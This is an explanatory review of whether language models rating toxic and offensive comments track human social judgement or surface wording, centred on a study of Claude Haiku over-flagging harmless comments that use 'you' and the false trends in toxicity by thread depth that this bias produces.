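# Whether language models reproduce human social judgements or only surface textual patterns

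## Matching human ratings and tracking the judgement behind them

Language models are computer programs, trained on very large collections of text, that write text in reply to a request. They can also rate how offensive a comment is, how appropriate an action seems, or how trustworthy a news site is. Each of these is a social judgement, meaning a person's evaluation of conduct or speech by shared standards. Researchers and companies used to pay people for such ratings, but increasingly they use a model instead, because its ratings cost little and are often close to the human ones. Whether this closeness means the model evaluates the comment in anything like the way people do is disputed.

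In *Ruddit*, Hada, Sudhir and colleagues (2021) had American crowd workers (people paid per small task over the internet) judge a comment from the discussion site Reddit, "You look like a lesbian mechanic who has a shell collection," against other comments. Their pooled judgements placed it between 0.2 and 0.6 on a scale from −1 (as supportive as possible) to 1 (as offensive as possible). If a language model rated the same comment 0.4, it would be about right, but there would be two quite different possible explanations for its answer.

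One hypothesis is that the model responds to what made the raters object, namely a comparison meant to hurt a stranger by mocking their looks. The other is that it responds to words that usually accompany objection. Words for minorities often appear in abusive comments, and "you look like" may too, so a sentence with both gets a high rating regardless of its effect on anyone. On this account, the model relies on surface features, which are properties of the wording, such as a swear word or a pronoun, that a program can detect without grasping what the text does or means socially. Both hypotheses predict the same rating for the shell-collection comment. Only other sentences, or altered versions of this one, can distinguish them, so much depends on what a study asks the model to rate.

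### How many opinions become one number

Researchers construct the gold label, the reference rating against which a model is scored, from human judgements. The simplest way is to have raters choose between categories. In *Ex Machina*, Wulczyn, Thain and Dixon (2016) asked crowd workers whether comments from Wikipedia's discussion pages contained a personal attack, with at least ten workers rating each of more than 115,000 comments. If seven of ten raters say yes, the gold label can be the majority vote, "attack", or the share, 0.7. The majority vote discards how strongly raters agreed, so a comment that six of ten consider an attack gets the same label as one that all ten do. The models that Wulczyn and colleagues trained on the shares did better than those trained on majority votes, even at predicting the majority vote.

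Rating scales preserve differences of degree. Each rater picks a number, say from 1 to 5, and the gold label is the mean. But people use scales differently, and their ratings drift over time. In *Best-Worst Scaling More Reliable than Rating Scales*, Kiritchenko and Mohammad (2017) had workers rate English words and phrases from −4 (extremely negative) to 4 (extremely positive). When the same worker saw the same term again, minutes to days later, the second rating differed from the first 37% of the time, by 1.27 points on average.

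Best-worst scaling avoids asking for a number at all. A rater sees four items, A, B, C and D, and picks the one with most of some quality and the one with least. If A is the most offensive and D the least, those two answers settle five of the six possible pairs; only B against C stays open. Each item comes up in several different sets of four, and its score is

$$\text{score} = \frac{\text{times chosen as most offensive} - \text{times chosen as least offensive}}{\text{times judged}}$$

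In Kiritchenko and Mohammad's comparison, best-worst scaling matched the rating scale's best reliability with about 30% of the judgements. The gap in reliability was widest on awkward phrases. For positive phrases built on a negation, such as "nothing wrong", scores from the two halves of the raters correlated at 0.79 under best-worst scaling and 0.17 under the rating scale.

Ruddit applied the method to 6,000 Reddit comments. Each comment appeared in eight sets of four, and six people judged each set, giving 48 judgements per comment. Hada and colleagues defined offence broadly, including hurtful sarcasm and name-calling with or without abusive words, and told raters to follow their instincts. "Don't worry, she's going to be fine" scored −0.75. When they split the judgements at random and scored the comments separately from each half, the two sets of scores correlated at 0.88, where 1 would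 be a perfect match.

So a model has something stable to track, but there is a good deal of disagreement underneath it. *A Taxonomy of Rater Disagreements* (2023) lists four sources for toxic comments: differences between the raters, problems in the comment itself, unclear instructions and randomness. Xu and Jurgens (2026), in *Beyond Consensus*, a survey of this research, cite a finding that raters contradict themselves about a quarter of the time across four language tasks. When Nakamura, Tan and Yean (2026) rewrote the vague coding rules for one political-science task in *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation*, chance-corrected agreement among their three human coders rose from about 0.27 to 0.64. Better instructions will not remove all disagreement, because people (and groups of people) take offence at different things. *Agreeing to Disagree* (2021) treats this as an inherent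 part of rating offensive language, to be measured and analysed. A mean of 3 on a five-point scale may come from raters who all find a comment mildly rude, or from two camps, one that finds it harmless and one that finds it vile. A model that predicts 3 matches the mean in both cases but does not distinguish between them.

### Correlation, average error and kappa

Agreement, in this literature, is how closely two sets of ratings match, and the three common measures of it can give quite different impressions of the same model. Write $m_i$ for the model's rating of comment $i$, $h_i$ for the raters' mean, bars for averages over all $n$ comments. The correlation coefficient is

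$$r = \frac{\sum_i (m_i-\bar m)(h_i-\bar h)}{\sqrt{\sum_i (m_i-\bar m)^2}\,\sqrt{\sum_i (h_i-\bar h)^2}}$$

It runs from −1 to 1 and measures whether the model's ratings rise and fall in step with the people's. The mean absolute error measures how far off they are:

$$\text{MAE} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_i |m_i - h_i|$$

A model's ratings can correlate perfectly with human ratings and still be far from them. Suppose raters give four comments mean scores of 1.0, 1.5, 2.0 and 2.5 on a five-point scale of offensiveness, and a model gives them 3.0, 3.5, 4.0 and 4.5. The correlation is exactly 1, but the average error is 2 points, half the length of the scale. A website that deleted every comment rated 3 or above would delete all four using the model's ratings and none using the raters'. A model can also make small errors without distinguishing between comments, for example by answering 2 to everything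 when nearly every comment has a mean rating close to 2.

For categories the usual measure is Cohen's kappa, which corrects for the agreement that two raters would reach by luck:

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1-p_e}$$

Here $p_o$ is the share of items to which the two raters give the same label, and $p_e$ is the sum, over all labels, of the product of the two raters' rates of using that label. A kappa of 1 means full agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance. The correction lowers the score most when one label is rare. Nakamura and colleagues ran four tasks in which fewer than 14% of the labels were positive. Their coders agreed on more than 85% of the texts, yet a chance-corrected measure closely related to kappa stayed below 0.45. Piot, Otero and colleagues (2025), in *Can LLMs Evaluate What They Cannot Annotate?*, object that kappa counts every disagreement as an error, as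 though each comment had one right answer, which is a strange assumption for hate speech.

### One human rater as the yardstick

Whether a kappa of 0.5 is good depends on what a person would get. In the single-rater benchmark, researchers take out one rater, measure how well that rater matches the others, and hold the model to the same standard. Piot and colleagues did this for three hate speech datasets with three raters per post. Individual raters reached a kappa of about 0.84 against the other raters on a Spanish dataset, but only about 0.47 and 0.48 on two English ones. A model with a kappa of 0.5 would therefore do much worse than a typical person on the Spanish posts and slightly better on the English ones.

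Calderon, Reichart and Dror (2025), in *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge*, turned the idea into a formal test. Remove rater $j$. For each item $i$, let $S(f,i,j)$ be the share of the remaining raters whose label matches the model's, and $S(h_j,i,j)$ the share whose label matches rater $j$'s. The model's advantage over that rater is how often it does at least as well:

$$\rho_j = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i} \mathbf{1}\big[S(f,i,j) \ge S(h_j,i,j)\big]$$

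The researcher computes the same quantity with the roles reversed, subtracts a small allowance from the human's figure because people cost more, and tests whether the model's figure is higher by more than chance would explain. If the model beats at least half the raters this way, the researcher is justified in using it in place of a person.

That procedure needs the same people to rate every item, which large datasets rarely offer. Omar, Dror and colleagues (2026), in *AltRA-Test*, therefore draw three human ratings per item at random, replace one with the model's, and test whether agreement among the three falls. By default, they accept up to 10% more disagreement. Across 20 datasets and 18 models, 95 of 201 model-dataset pairings passed when each model had its best style of prompt. Results depended heavily on the task. Every model that handles text passed on a set of restaurant reviews,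 but none passed on Measuring Hate Speech, the source of one of the two English datasets just mentioned, including recent commercial systems such as Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.6 Terra.

Passing the benchmark means that a model can stand in for one more rater from the same pool. The way the benchmark is calculated is a reason not to read more into the result. Any one person's moods, mistakes and personal dislikes pull their ratings away from the group's. A program with no personal dislikes therefore starts with an advantage, even if it is very crude.

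### A rule that only spots swear words

In an invented example, raters find 20 of 100 comments offensive. Sixteen of those 20 contain a swear word, as do 8 of the 80 inoffensive comments. A crude rule labels a comment offensive if it contains a swear word and inoffensive otherwise.

| | Swear word | No swear word | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Offensive to raters | 16 | 4 | 20 |
| Inoffensive to raters | 8 | 72 | 80 |
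| Total | 24 | 76 | 100 |

The rule is right on 16 + 72 = 88 comments. Chance agreement is 0.20 × 0.24 + 0.80 × 0.76 = 0.656, so kappa is (0.88 − 0.656) / (1 − 0.656), or about 0.65. That would put it well above the individual human raters in both of the English datasets that Piot and colleagues examined. But the rule doesn't test whether a comment insults anyone, so it misses all four insults in clean language and wrongly flags eight comments whose swearing is aimed at nobody.

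Of the 6,000 comments in Ruddit, 868 contain a swear word. Most of those lean towards the offensive end, but some are merely enthusiastic ("Hell yes"). Hada and colleagues tested how far their models depended on swearing by removing all 868. Their best model, a small one by present standards that had been further trained on Ruddit's scores, fell from a correlation of 0.89 to 0.81. The remaining comments cover a narrower range of scores, which by itself tends to lower a correlation, so it is hard to tell how much of the drop came from losing the swear words. The model had evidently learned more than swear words, but we can't tell from the correlation whether it was detecting insult and mockery or could have been relying on other individual words.

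### What can separate the two hypotheses

The easiest check is to run a simple text classifier on the same data. Wulczyn and colleagues built one that used counts of short character strings and had no access to the conversation or its participants. It predicted the verdict of a group of raters as well as the pooled votes of three other raters did. If such a classifier can do that on a dataset, a language model's high score on the same dataset is no evidence of judgement. A language model that clearly beats the classifier must be using something the classifier lacks. That may still be subtler patterns in the wording, so the comparison is more useful for discounting a high score than for showing judgement.

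A stronger test is to make a minimal edit, a small change of wording that alters either the meaning or a surface feature and leaves the rest as it was, and see how the rating changes. Changing the first word of the shell-collection comment gives "I look like a lesbian mechanic who has a shell collection", a self-deprecating joke that still contains the word for a minority. The rating should fall a good deal if the model tracks the insult, but hardly change if the model reacts to the word. Other edits alter a surface feature while the content stays harmless. Yue and Vance (2026), in *"You" Is Not Toxic*, found that Anthropic's model Claude Haiku called "I recommend you also read this awesome article" toxic and changed its verdict when "they" replaced "you".

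That is very clear evidence of surface reliance, since nothing in either sentence deserves the label. Most edits are harder to interpret. Swapping a pronoun in a real insult changes whom it targets, which people may reasonably care about, so the edited version needs new human ratings before anyone can call the model's reaction a mistake. An edit also tests only the feature it changes, so a model can pass a hundred pronoun swaps and still rely on a feature nobody thought to change.

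A conjoint experiment varies several features together. The researcher assembles each comment from randomly chosen features, such as whether it contains a swear word, whether it is aimed at the reader or a third person, and whether it is about someone's argument or their looks. Because the combinations are random, the difference between the average ratings of comments with and without a swear word estimates how much swearing changes the rating, on average across the other features. This estimate is the weight given to swearing. Running the experiment on both people and a model gives two sets of weights to compare. The comparison would reveal a model that agrees with people overall but gives swearing twice the weight they do and the target half, a difference that a correlation between the ratings would hide. The experiment can only measure the features the researcher included, and some random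 combinations produce comments no one would write. People and the model could also arrive at matching weights in very different ways.

Models' errors can also be informative. Nakamura and colleagues had 13 language models and three doctoral students code texts for 14 political-science tasks. For each text, they set one student aside and called the text clear if the other two agreed and ambiguous if they did not. In the seven tasks with higher human agreement, the models' agreement with the student set aside averaged about 0.89 on clear texts and 0.66 on ambiguous ones. The models also disagreed more with each other on texts the students disagreed about. Nakamura and colleagues conclude that much of what looks like model error is ambiguity in the text or the coding rule, which seems right for the practical question of choosing a coder.

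Lower model accuracy on items where human raters disagree is only limited evidence that models track the judgement behind the ratings. No model can match every rater when raters disagree, so some drop is guaranteed. Older classifiers show the same pattern. *Agreeing to Disagree* reported that their F1 score (a measure combining missed cases and false alarms, with 1 as perfect) was about 0.91 on tweets where all five raters agreed and 0.62 where they split three to two, a finding repeated in *When Annotators Disagree, Topology Explains* (2025). Hard cases are often those where the wording conflicts with the meaning or where both are unclear, and a model that relies on surface patterns will struggle with them just as one that tracks meaning does.

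Checking whether a model's errors follow a feature that should not matter is more telling than an overall agreement score. Yue and Vance give a small worked example. Suppose 10% of comments are toxic at every depth of a discussion, from the opening comment down to the sixth level of replies. A model catches 80% of the toxic comments. It wrongly flags 5% of the harmless ones at the top and one percentage point more at each level down. Its kappa is 0.58, which is respectable by the human figures above, yet its labels show toxicity rising steadily with depth when the true rate is constant. With the same kappa but errors spread evenly across levels, this false trend would not appear. Such a pattern shows where the model goes wrong but not why. Deep replies differ from opening comments in many ways, and it takes an edit or an experiment to find out which of them the model reacts to.

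All of these checks assume that the model is rating the comment rather than repeating an answer from its training data. A 2021 paper quotes the shell-collection comment as an example of implicit offence, and the training data of later models may well include that paper. Using items that were never published, or were written after a model's training ended, rules this out, but not much else. The swear-word rule doesn't depend on memorised comments, so it would do just as well on new ones as long as people keep swearing in the same way.

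### People read the surface too

Human raters, like the model, rely partly on wording. *Hidden behind the obvious* (2022), a study of keywords in abusive language, found that crowd raters tend to rely on these keywords and that experts do so less. *Who and What?* (Maurer, Linde and Lapesa, 2026) looked for what predicts individual ratings in several datasets of harmful language. In one of them, 1,500 Reddit comments rated for offensiveness, the presence of hateful or vulgar words was among the few predictors to pass a strict statistical filter, and it had more influence on the ratings of older raters. No characteristic of the raters passed the filter on its own.

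This evidence has the same weakness as a model's correlation score. Comments that contain hateful words tend to be hateful, so raters who judged only by meaning would also appear to follow the words. But this doesn't easily explain the influence of age, since younger and older raters saw the same comments, so raters probably do have some sensitivity to the vocabulary itself. That sensitivity is not always an error, because by common standards a slur is part of what makes a remark offensive.

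So the two hypotheses are the ends of a range, and a model's place on it depends on which features move its ratings, by how much, and whether they move people's ratings to the same extent. Applying the single-rater benchmark to one feature at a time also helps here. Among news comments that most raters considered harmless, Yue and Vance found that a single human rater flagged 5.9% of those without the word "you" or one of its forms, and 10.0% of those with four or more. People are also a little more likely to see hostility in a comment that keeps addressing someone, so a model's reaction to the word can be called a distortion only if it exceeds that rise.

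## The word "you" in toxic-comment ratings

The word "you" affects Claude Haiku's ratings far more than people's. Yue and Vance found that the model flagged 12.1% of harmless news comments that contained no form of the word, and 50.9% of those with four or more uses of it. For a single human rater, the rise was only from 5.9% to 10.0%. Since "you" is not offensive in itself, the model seems to be following the wording. Yue and Vance also edited the word out of thousands of comments, and the results of that experiment are harder to interpret.

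Yue and Vance ran the study because Perspective, the usual tool for this kind of research, is about to shut down. Perspective is a free service from Google's subsidiary Jigsaw that scores the toxicity of a short text from 0 to 1. In *Bye Bye PERSPECTIVE API*, Hartmann, Tonneau and colleagues (2026) found 241 papers that used or studied it. Jigsaw's *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period* gives 31 December 2026 as the service's last day and offers users no help moving to another tool. Yue and Vance expect researchers to use language models for the next measurements.

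Perspective was never a very firm standard. Hartmann and colleagues point out that it scored each text without the conversation around it, and that Jigsaw retrained it without version numbers. When one group of researchers rescored a well-known set of prompts with a later version, the number counted as toxic fell by 49%. Disagreement with Perspective is therefore weak evidence against a new tool. Yue and Vance compared the language models with people's votes instead.

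### The news comments and their raters

The votes come from Civil Comments, a collection of about two million comments that readers posted on independent English-language news sites. *Misclassification in Automated Content Analysis Causes Bias in Regression* dates the comments to between 2015 and 2017. Borkan, Dixon and colleagues introduced the rated version in *Nuanced Metrics for Measuring Unintended Bias with Real Data for Text Classification* (2019) to test whether toxicity classifiers react to words that are not toxic, such as "gay" and "muslim", so the collection suits a study of "you" rather well.

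Raters chose between "very toxic", "toxic", "hard to say" and "not toxic". A comment counted as toxic if it was rude, disrespectful or unreasonable enough to make someone likely to leave the discussion. Each rater saw the comment alone, without the comment it replied to. Two thirds of the comments have four raters, and some have many more. The gold label is "toxic" if at least half of a comment's raters chose "very toxic" or "toxic". The other comments are called harmless here, although a minority of raters may have rated them toxic.

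Yue and Vance worked out which comments replied to which and kept the discussions with at least two comments. That left 1,251,487 comments in 270,967 threads, 7.6% of them toxic by the raters' vote. They asked Haiku 5.5 the same question as the raters, with the same four answers, and counted "toxic" and "very toxic" as flags. Claude Sonnet 5.5, from the same company, rated a 5% sample of 60,668 comments. Five smaller models that anyone can download (Qwen, Gemma, OLMo-2, Granite and Llama) also rated that sample, and Qwen rated the whole collection.

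Yue and Vance also ran seven older classifiers, which are small models trained only to score text for toxicity, hate or offence. One of them, Detoxify, was trained on data that Jigsaw released. They used it in place of Perspective, which no longer accepts new users. For the single-rater benchmark, they chose one of each comment's raters at random.

### False alarms rise with every "you"

Sonnet's false alarms follow the same pattern as Haiku's, rising from 16.5% of harmless comments with no second-person word to 51.5% of those with four or more. Detoxify's rise from 2.6% to 8.4%. Haiku's rise also appears among comments of similar length, so it is less likely to occur only because long comments contain more of everything, including insults.

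Another possibility is that the harmless comments with many second-person words are the borderline ones, which some raters did object to. Yue and Vance checked this by keeping only the 73% of harmless comments that no rater had marked as toxic, insulting, threatening or anything else objectionable on the form. Haiku still flagged 8.3% of those without a second-person word and 42.9% of those with four or more.

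The raters may all have missed some real rudeness, and the examples make this hard to dismiss. Haiku called 64 comments toxic that no rater had, then called them not toxic when "they" replaced "you". Yue and Vance print twelve of these comments, and the only friendly one is the sentence mentioned in the last section, "I recommend you also read this awesome article". Others include "You're lecturing a fence post" and "Clearly, you ate lead paint chips as a child".

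Most people would call the remark about paint chips rude, and it is odd that no rater did. Haiku's verdict on the original seems reasonable. Its verdict on the edited version, "Clearly, they ate lead paint chips as a child", is more questionable, but it can be defended because the question was whether a comment would make someone leave the discussion, and people are more likely to leave over an insult to themselves than over one to somebody else. So the printed pairs, apart from the friendly one, don't prove much, and the averages over thousands of edited comments are better evidence.

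### Rewriting "you" as "they"

A short program found all 24,116 comments in the 5% sample that contained a second-person word. It replaced "you" with "they" or "them", "your" with "their", and so on, leaving the rest of the text unchanged. Yue and Vance then shuffled the originals together with the edited versions and had Haiku rate them all in one batch. Using one batch matters because Haiku doesn't always give the same answer twice. When it rated the unchanged sample again, 2.4% of its flags were different.

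Among harmless comments with one second-person word, the edit lowered the share that Haiku flagged by 4.8 percentage points. The drop was 8.7 points for comments with two such words, 13.0 for those with three, and 12.0 for those with four or more.

The program's edits are sometimes clumsy ("I bet you're wrong" becomes "I bet them're wrong"), and a model might rate a garbled insult as milder. Two further tests checked for this. In the first, Sonnet paraphrased 4,000 comments twice, once keeping "you" and once using the third person, with instructions to preserve the tone and level of rudeness. Among harmless replies at least two levels down in a thread, Haiku flagged 26.7% of the paraphrases with "you" and 18.1% of those without. The drop was nearly the same when the program edited comments of the same kind, from 28.4% to 19.5%. In the second test, the program changed "they" to "you" in harmless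 replies that had no second-person words, and Haiku's flags rose from 9.8% to 14.6%. If clumsy wording explained the results, both of the program's edits should have moved the ratings in the same direction, but removing "you" lowered them and adding it raised them.

The pronoun does cause flags, but fewer than the opening figures suggest. Harmless comments with four or more second-person words are flagged about 39 points more often than those with none, and removing the words closes about 12 points of that gap. The rest must come from other features that tend to accompany "you" and remain after the edit. For example, "They have absolutely no idea what they are talking about" is still contemptuous and still reads like one side of an argument. Across all harmless comments in the sample, the edit lowered Haiku's false-alarm rate from 18.8% to 15.8%, leaving about five in six of the false alarms.

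Adding "you" changed the older classifiers' flag rates only slightly, by between −0.6 and +2.7 points. This is a little surprising, since one would expect a small classifier to react crudely to single words. Part of the reason may be that three of the seven were trained on Civil Comments ratings, from which a classifier can learn that "you" is a poor predictor of toxicity.

### A rise in toxicity that the crowd did not see

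This bias accounts for a sixth of the false alarms, but it is much more damaging when a researcher uses the labels to compare different parts of a conversation, because "you" is more common in some parts than in others. Among harmless comments, 23% of those that open a thread contain a second-person word, compared with 61% of those six or more replies down, because people there are mostly answering each other.

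Researchers can test whether online discussions get nastier as they go on by fitting a straight line to toxicity against reply depth. The share of toxic comments falls by 0.12 percentage points with each level according to the crowd's votes, but rises by 0.93 points according to Haiku's labels. The rise in Haiku's labels amounts to almost 5 points from the opening comment to the fifth level of replies, in a collection where fewer than 8% of comments are toxic. Yue and Vance drew random samples of 10,000 to 100,000 comments and tested whether toxicity in each rose significantly, fell significantly or did neither. Haiku's labels and the crowd's led to different results in 70% to 100% of the samples, depending on sample size.

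Haiku's slope is 1.05 points above the crowd's, and two checks connect this excess with "you". When Yue and Vance compared only comments with the same number of second-person words, the excess disappeared. When they rewrote the pronouns in the 5% sample, it fell by two thirds, from 1.23 to 0.40. The first check removes more because it also holds constant whatever comes along with "you", such as a question or a disagreement, while the rewrite changes only the pronoun.

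### Splitting the slope into its parts

Some simple algebra shows which errors can produce a false trend. Let $Z_i$ be 1 if the crowd calls comment $i$ toxic and 0 if not, and let $Y_i$ be 1 if the model flags it and 0 if not. Write $x_i$ for the comment's depth. The slope of the best-fitting line is a weighted sum of the labels:

$$L(Z)=\sum_i w_i Z_i,\qquad w_i=\frac{x_i-\bar x}{\sum_j (x_j-\bar x)^2}$$

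Comments deeper than average have positive weights, shallower ones have negative weights, and the weights add up to zero. The model's slope, $L(Y)$, is the same weighted sum with $Y_i$ in place of $Z_i$.

Now let $t$ be the share of toxic comments that the model flags, and $f$ the share of harmless ones. For a toxic comment, write $Y_i$ as $t+(Y_i-t)$. For a harmless one, write it as $f+(Y_i-f)$. This changes nothing, but the sum now separates:

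$$L(Y)=t\sum_{\text{toxic}}w_i+f\sum_{\text{harmless}}w_i+S_T+S_F$$

$$S_T=\sum_{\text{toxic}}w_i(Y_i-t),\qquad S_F=\sum_{\text{harmless}}w_i(Y_i-f)$$

The sum of the weights over the toxic comments is just $L(Z)$. Since all the weights add up to zero, the sum over the harmless ones must be $-L(Z)$. Therefore

$$L(Y)=(t-f)\,L(Z)+S_F+S_T$$

The first term is the crowd's slope multiplied by a number below 1. If a model's errors fall evenly over all depths, the other two terms are zero on average, and the model's output shows a weaker version of the true trend. As long as the model flags toxic comments more often than harmless ones, only uneven errors can create a false trend or reverse a true one. $S_F$ measures how unevenly the false alarms fall across depths, and $S_T$ measures the same for the toxic comments that the model catches.

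If there were only two depths, opening comments and replies, the slope would be the percentage for replies minus the percentage for opening comments.

| | Opening comments | Replies |
|---|---|---|
| All comments | 450 | 400 |
| Toxic to the crowd | 90 (20%) | 40 (10%) |
| Toxic and flagged | 54 | 24 |
| Harmless but flagged | 36 | 108 |
| All flagged | 90 (20%) | 132 (33%) |

Toxicity falls by 10 points from opening comments to replies in the crowd's ratings, but rises by 13 in the model's. The model catches 60% of toxic comments at both depths, so $S_T$ is zero. It flags 144 of the 720 harmless comments, or 20%, so the first term is (0.6 − 0.2) × −10 = −4 points. There are 360 harmless comments at each depth, so an even spread would put 72 false alarms at each. The opening comments have 36 fewer, which is 8% of all 450 opening comments, and the replies have 36 more, which is 9% of all 400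 replies. $S_F$ is therefore 8 + 9 = 17 points, and the total is −4 + 17 = 13.

Haiku flags 65.1% of the toxic comments and 18.8% of the harmless ones, a difference of 0.463, so the first term is 0.463 × −0.12, or about −0.06. The uneven false alarms add 0.94 and the uneven catches add 0.04. The three terms sum to the reported rise of 0.93, apart from rounding. Nearly all of the false trend comes from Haiku flagging harmless comments more often the deeper they are.

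The formula also shows why a standard correction fails. Researchers who know a classifier's error rates often divide its slope by $t-f$ to undo the shrinking. This restores the first term but enlarges the other two. For Haiku, it increases a false rise from 0.93 to 2.02 points per level.

### Flagging no more comments than the crowd does

Haiku flags 22% of all comments as toxic and Sonnet flags 27%, while the crowd flags 7.6%. The models may have a lower threshold for toxicity, and mildly rude comments may become more common deeper in a thread. If so, the rise would be real, and the crowd's majority vote would be too strict to show it.

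To match Haiku's strictness, Yue and Vance lowered the threshold at which the human ratings counted a comment as toxic. They ranked the comments by the share of raters who had called them toxic, then counted as many from the top of the list as Haiku flags. The slope was −0.07, so the raters' votes show no rise even at this threshold.

The other way is to raise the models' threshold for calling a comment toxic. Haiku and Sonnet rated each comment in the 5% sample from 0 to 100, and Yue and Vance counted only the highest-rated comments as flagged, matching the number the crowd called toxic. They did the same with the open models, using the probability each gave to the two toxic answers. All seven models still over-reacted to "you". Depending on the model, the false-alarm rate for comments that used "you" or one of its forms at least four times was between 3.3 and 5.1 times the rate for comments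 that never did. For a single rater, the ratio was about 1.7.

However, the false trend shrank considerably. Haiku's slope was now 0.39 points above the crowd's and Sonnet's was 0.49 above. Four of the open models were between 0.18 and 0.26 above it, and Gemma showed no clear excess. About two thirds of Haiku's excess therefore depended on how it gave its answer. The stricter threshold was not the main reason, because Haiku's excess was still only 0.51 when its 0–100 ratings flagged 20% of comments. The new question also defined toxicity differently, so it is hard to say whether the definition or the finer scale made the difference. The threshold mattered more for Sonnet, whose excess was 1.22 when its ratings flagged 30% of comments.

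### Showing the model the earlier comment

Haiku, like the raters, saw each comment alone. Its results on replies got worse when it was also shown the previous comment, although this should have helped because "you" in a reply usually just refers to the previous commenter. Haiku's excess over the crowd's slope grew from 1.29 to 1.59 points per level, and the share of replies it flagged rose from 22.4% to 30.9%. Qwen had shown almost no false trend on comments alone, but it was 0.72 points above the crowd once it saw the previous comment. Sonnet's excess barely changed.

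Unlike Haiku, people called fewer replies toxic when they could see the comment being answered. Another group of researchers had shown some of the same replies to new raters, along with the comment each one answered. Of the 9,903 replies that Yue and Vance could use, the original raters had called 7.2% toxic, and the new raters called 1.2% toxic. Haiku flagged 30.4% when given the same information as the new raters.

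The rewriting experiment gives a partial explanation. When Haiku could see the earlier comment, changing the pronouns in the reply removed only 15% of its excess, and changing them in both comments removed 25%. Most of what remained came from exchanges in which both people address someone. In these, Haiku's false alarms rose from 36% at the first level of replies to 50% at the fifth and beyond, and they still rose from 30% to 41% after the edit. Haiku seems to react to signs of a quarrel, and it sees more of them when it has both comments. This is a guess, because nobody has tested the effect of editing signs other than the pronouns.

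Yue and Vance also told Haiku that addressing someone directly is not toxic in itself, but this did not help either. Haiku flagged slightly fewer comments overall, but its slope exceeded the crowd's by 1.50, up from 1.24. Letting the model reason at length before answering raised the excess to 2.07.

### Why a high kappa does not rule the bias out

Gemma agrees with the crowd less than Haiku does on single comments, but it gives a much better estimate of how toxicity changes with depth in a conversation. At the crowd's flag rate, Haiku's 0–100 ratings reach a kappa of 0.31 and Gemma's answers reach 0.26, so a researcher would normally choose Haiku. However, toxicity falls by 0.16 points per level in the crowd's votes on the same comments. It falls by 0.22 in Gemma's answers and rises by 0.23 in Haiku's ratings.

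This can happen because kappa, as in the last section's example, takes no account of which comments the errors fall on. Yue and Vance prove how much the slope can vary as a result. A model with a kappa of 0.9 that flagged as many comments as the crowd would raise nearly 9,000 false alarms in this collection and miss about as many toxic comments. If the false alarms all fell on the deepest harmless comments and the misses on the shallowest toxic ones, toxicity would seem to rise by 1.65 points per level. If the pattern were reversed, it would seem to fall by 1.30 points per level. Every slope in between is also possible at the same kappa, to within a tiny step.

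These are worst cases, and no real model makes errors in such a damaging pattern. Across all the models and classifiers in the study, a higher kappa usually went with a smaller distortion of the slope, and none with a kappa of 0.6 or more reversed a trend or created a significant one. The single-rater benchmark would also have given some warning, since a single rater reaches 0.43 on these comments and no language model got above 0.33. But it would only have shown that the models were worse than a person, not that their errors are concentrated deep in threads. Yue and Vance compared four prompts for Haiku, and the one with the best kappa, which included eight rated examples, also made the false trend worse.

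How much this matters depends on the question a study asks. *Do We Still Need Humans in the Loop?* (2026), a study of hate speech on TikTok, found that language models over-flagged comments about border control. These comments made up about 1% of the test set, and leaving them out changed the overall score by at most 0.004. The errors therefore didn't affect the study's conclusions, which were about overall performance, but they could have invalidated a comparison between topics.

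### An audit with about a thousand human labels

Yue and Vance's remedy is to check the trend directly. Their procedure, Threadsafe, uses the model's ratings to decide which comments people should label.

The model first rates every comment, and human raters label a small batch. From these labels, a simple statistical model learns to estimate the probability $p_i$ that raters would call comment $i$ toxic, given the language model's rating, the scores of some older classifiers and the comment's place in the thread. The procedure then picks more comments for people to label, in four rounds, and updates the estimates after each. A comment's chance of selection, $\pi_i$, is higher if it has a large weight in the slope and if its label is hard to predict. A deep reply that could go either way is a likely choice, while an obviously polite comment at average depth is an unlikely one. In simplified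 form, the final estimate is

$$\hat L=\sum_i w_i p_i+\sum_{\text{labelled}}\frac{w_i\,(Z_i-p_i)}{\pi_i}$$

The first sum is the slope calculated from the predictions. The second corrects it, using the comments whose crowd judgement is known. A comment that had a one in twenty chance of selection counts twenty times, because it represents itself and about nineteen others that were not selected. On average, the second sum equals the error in the first, so the estimate is right on average even when the predictions are poor, though it is then less precise.

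With 1,000 human labels, the typical margin of error is ±0.54 points per level, small enough to rule out Haiku's rise of 0.93. With 8,000 labels it is ±0.16, still too wide to distinguish the crowd's slight fall from no change. In simulated audits, the intervals contained the crowd's slope about 95% of the time, as intended. The procedure corrects the trend but not the individual labels, so it would not help a website that used Haiku to remove comments. It also treats the raters' judgements as correct, so if they would have judged differently after seeing the conversation, the audit has the same limitation.

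### The word itself, or being spoken to

The main gap in the rewriting experiment is that no person rated the edited comments, so some of Haiku's changed judgements may have been correct. The raters' votes on the original comments suggest that this could explain only part of Haiku's shift. Individual raters flag harmless comments with four or more second-person words about 4 points more often than those with none, and that difference includes the effects of everything else that comes with addressing someone. Changing the pronouns alone moved Haiku by 12 points on such comments. Even if the pronouns caused the entire difference among human raters, Haiku would be reacting about three times as strongly. This conclusion could be wrong only if something else about those comments made the raters more lenient.

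Haiku may be reacting to more than the word "you" itself. Removing the word lowered Haiku's flags by 8.9 points on harmless replies two or more levels down, but by only 2.9 points on opening comments, although both groups contained about two second-person words per comment. Yue and Vance's explanation is that "you" deep in a thread usually means the person being answered, whereas in an opening comment it may just as well mean people in general, as in "you can't get a doctor's appointment these days". A program that only counted words could not make this distinction. If the explanation is right, Haiku detects something about who is talking to whom, which is part of what a person would notice, but gives it far too much weight.

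Evidence from other platforms is mixed. On Reddit, the social network Gab and Wikipedia's discussion pages, Haiku answered each dataset's question about abuse, hate speech or personal attacks. It flagged harmless comments containing a second-person word between 2.9 and 7.8 points more often than those without one. In conversations between people and chatbots, where most harmless messages address the other side, the presence of such a word made no difference. If Haiku always reacted to the word in the same way, it should have flagged those messages more often too. But it still flagged messages with three or more second-person words more often than messages with none, and a reader who understood who was being addressed would be unlikely to object to a recommendation of an awesome article.

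Haiku agrees with the crowd on about 80% of the news comments, which is lower than the 92% a program would get by never flagging anything. Most of Haiku's disagreements with the crowd are false alarms. Five in six of these false alarms remain when "you" is removed, so something else must trigger them. Swear words and slurs are obvious candidates.

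## Slurs, speakers and context in hate speech ratings

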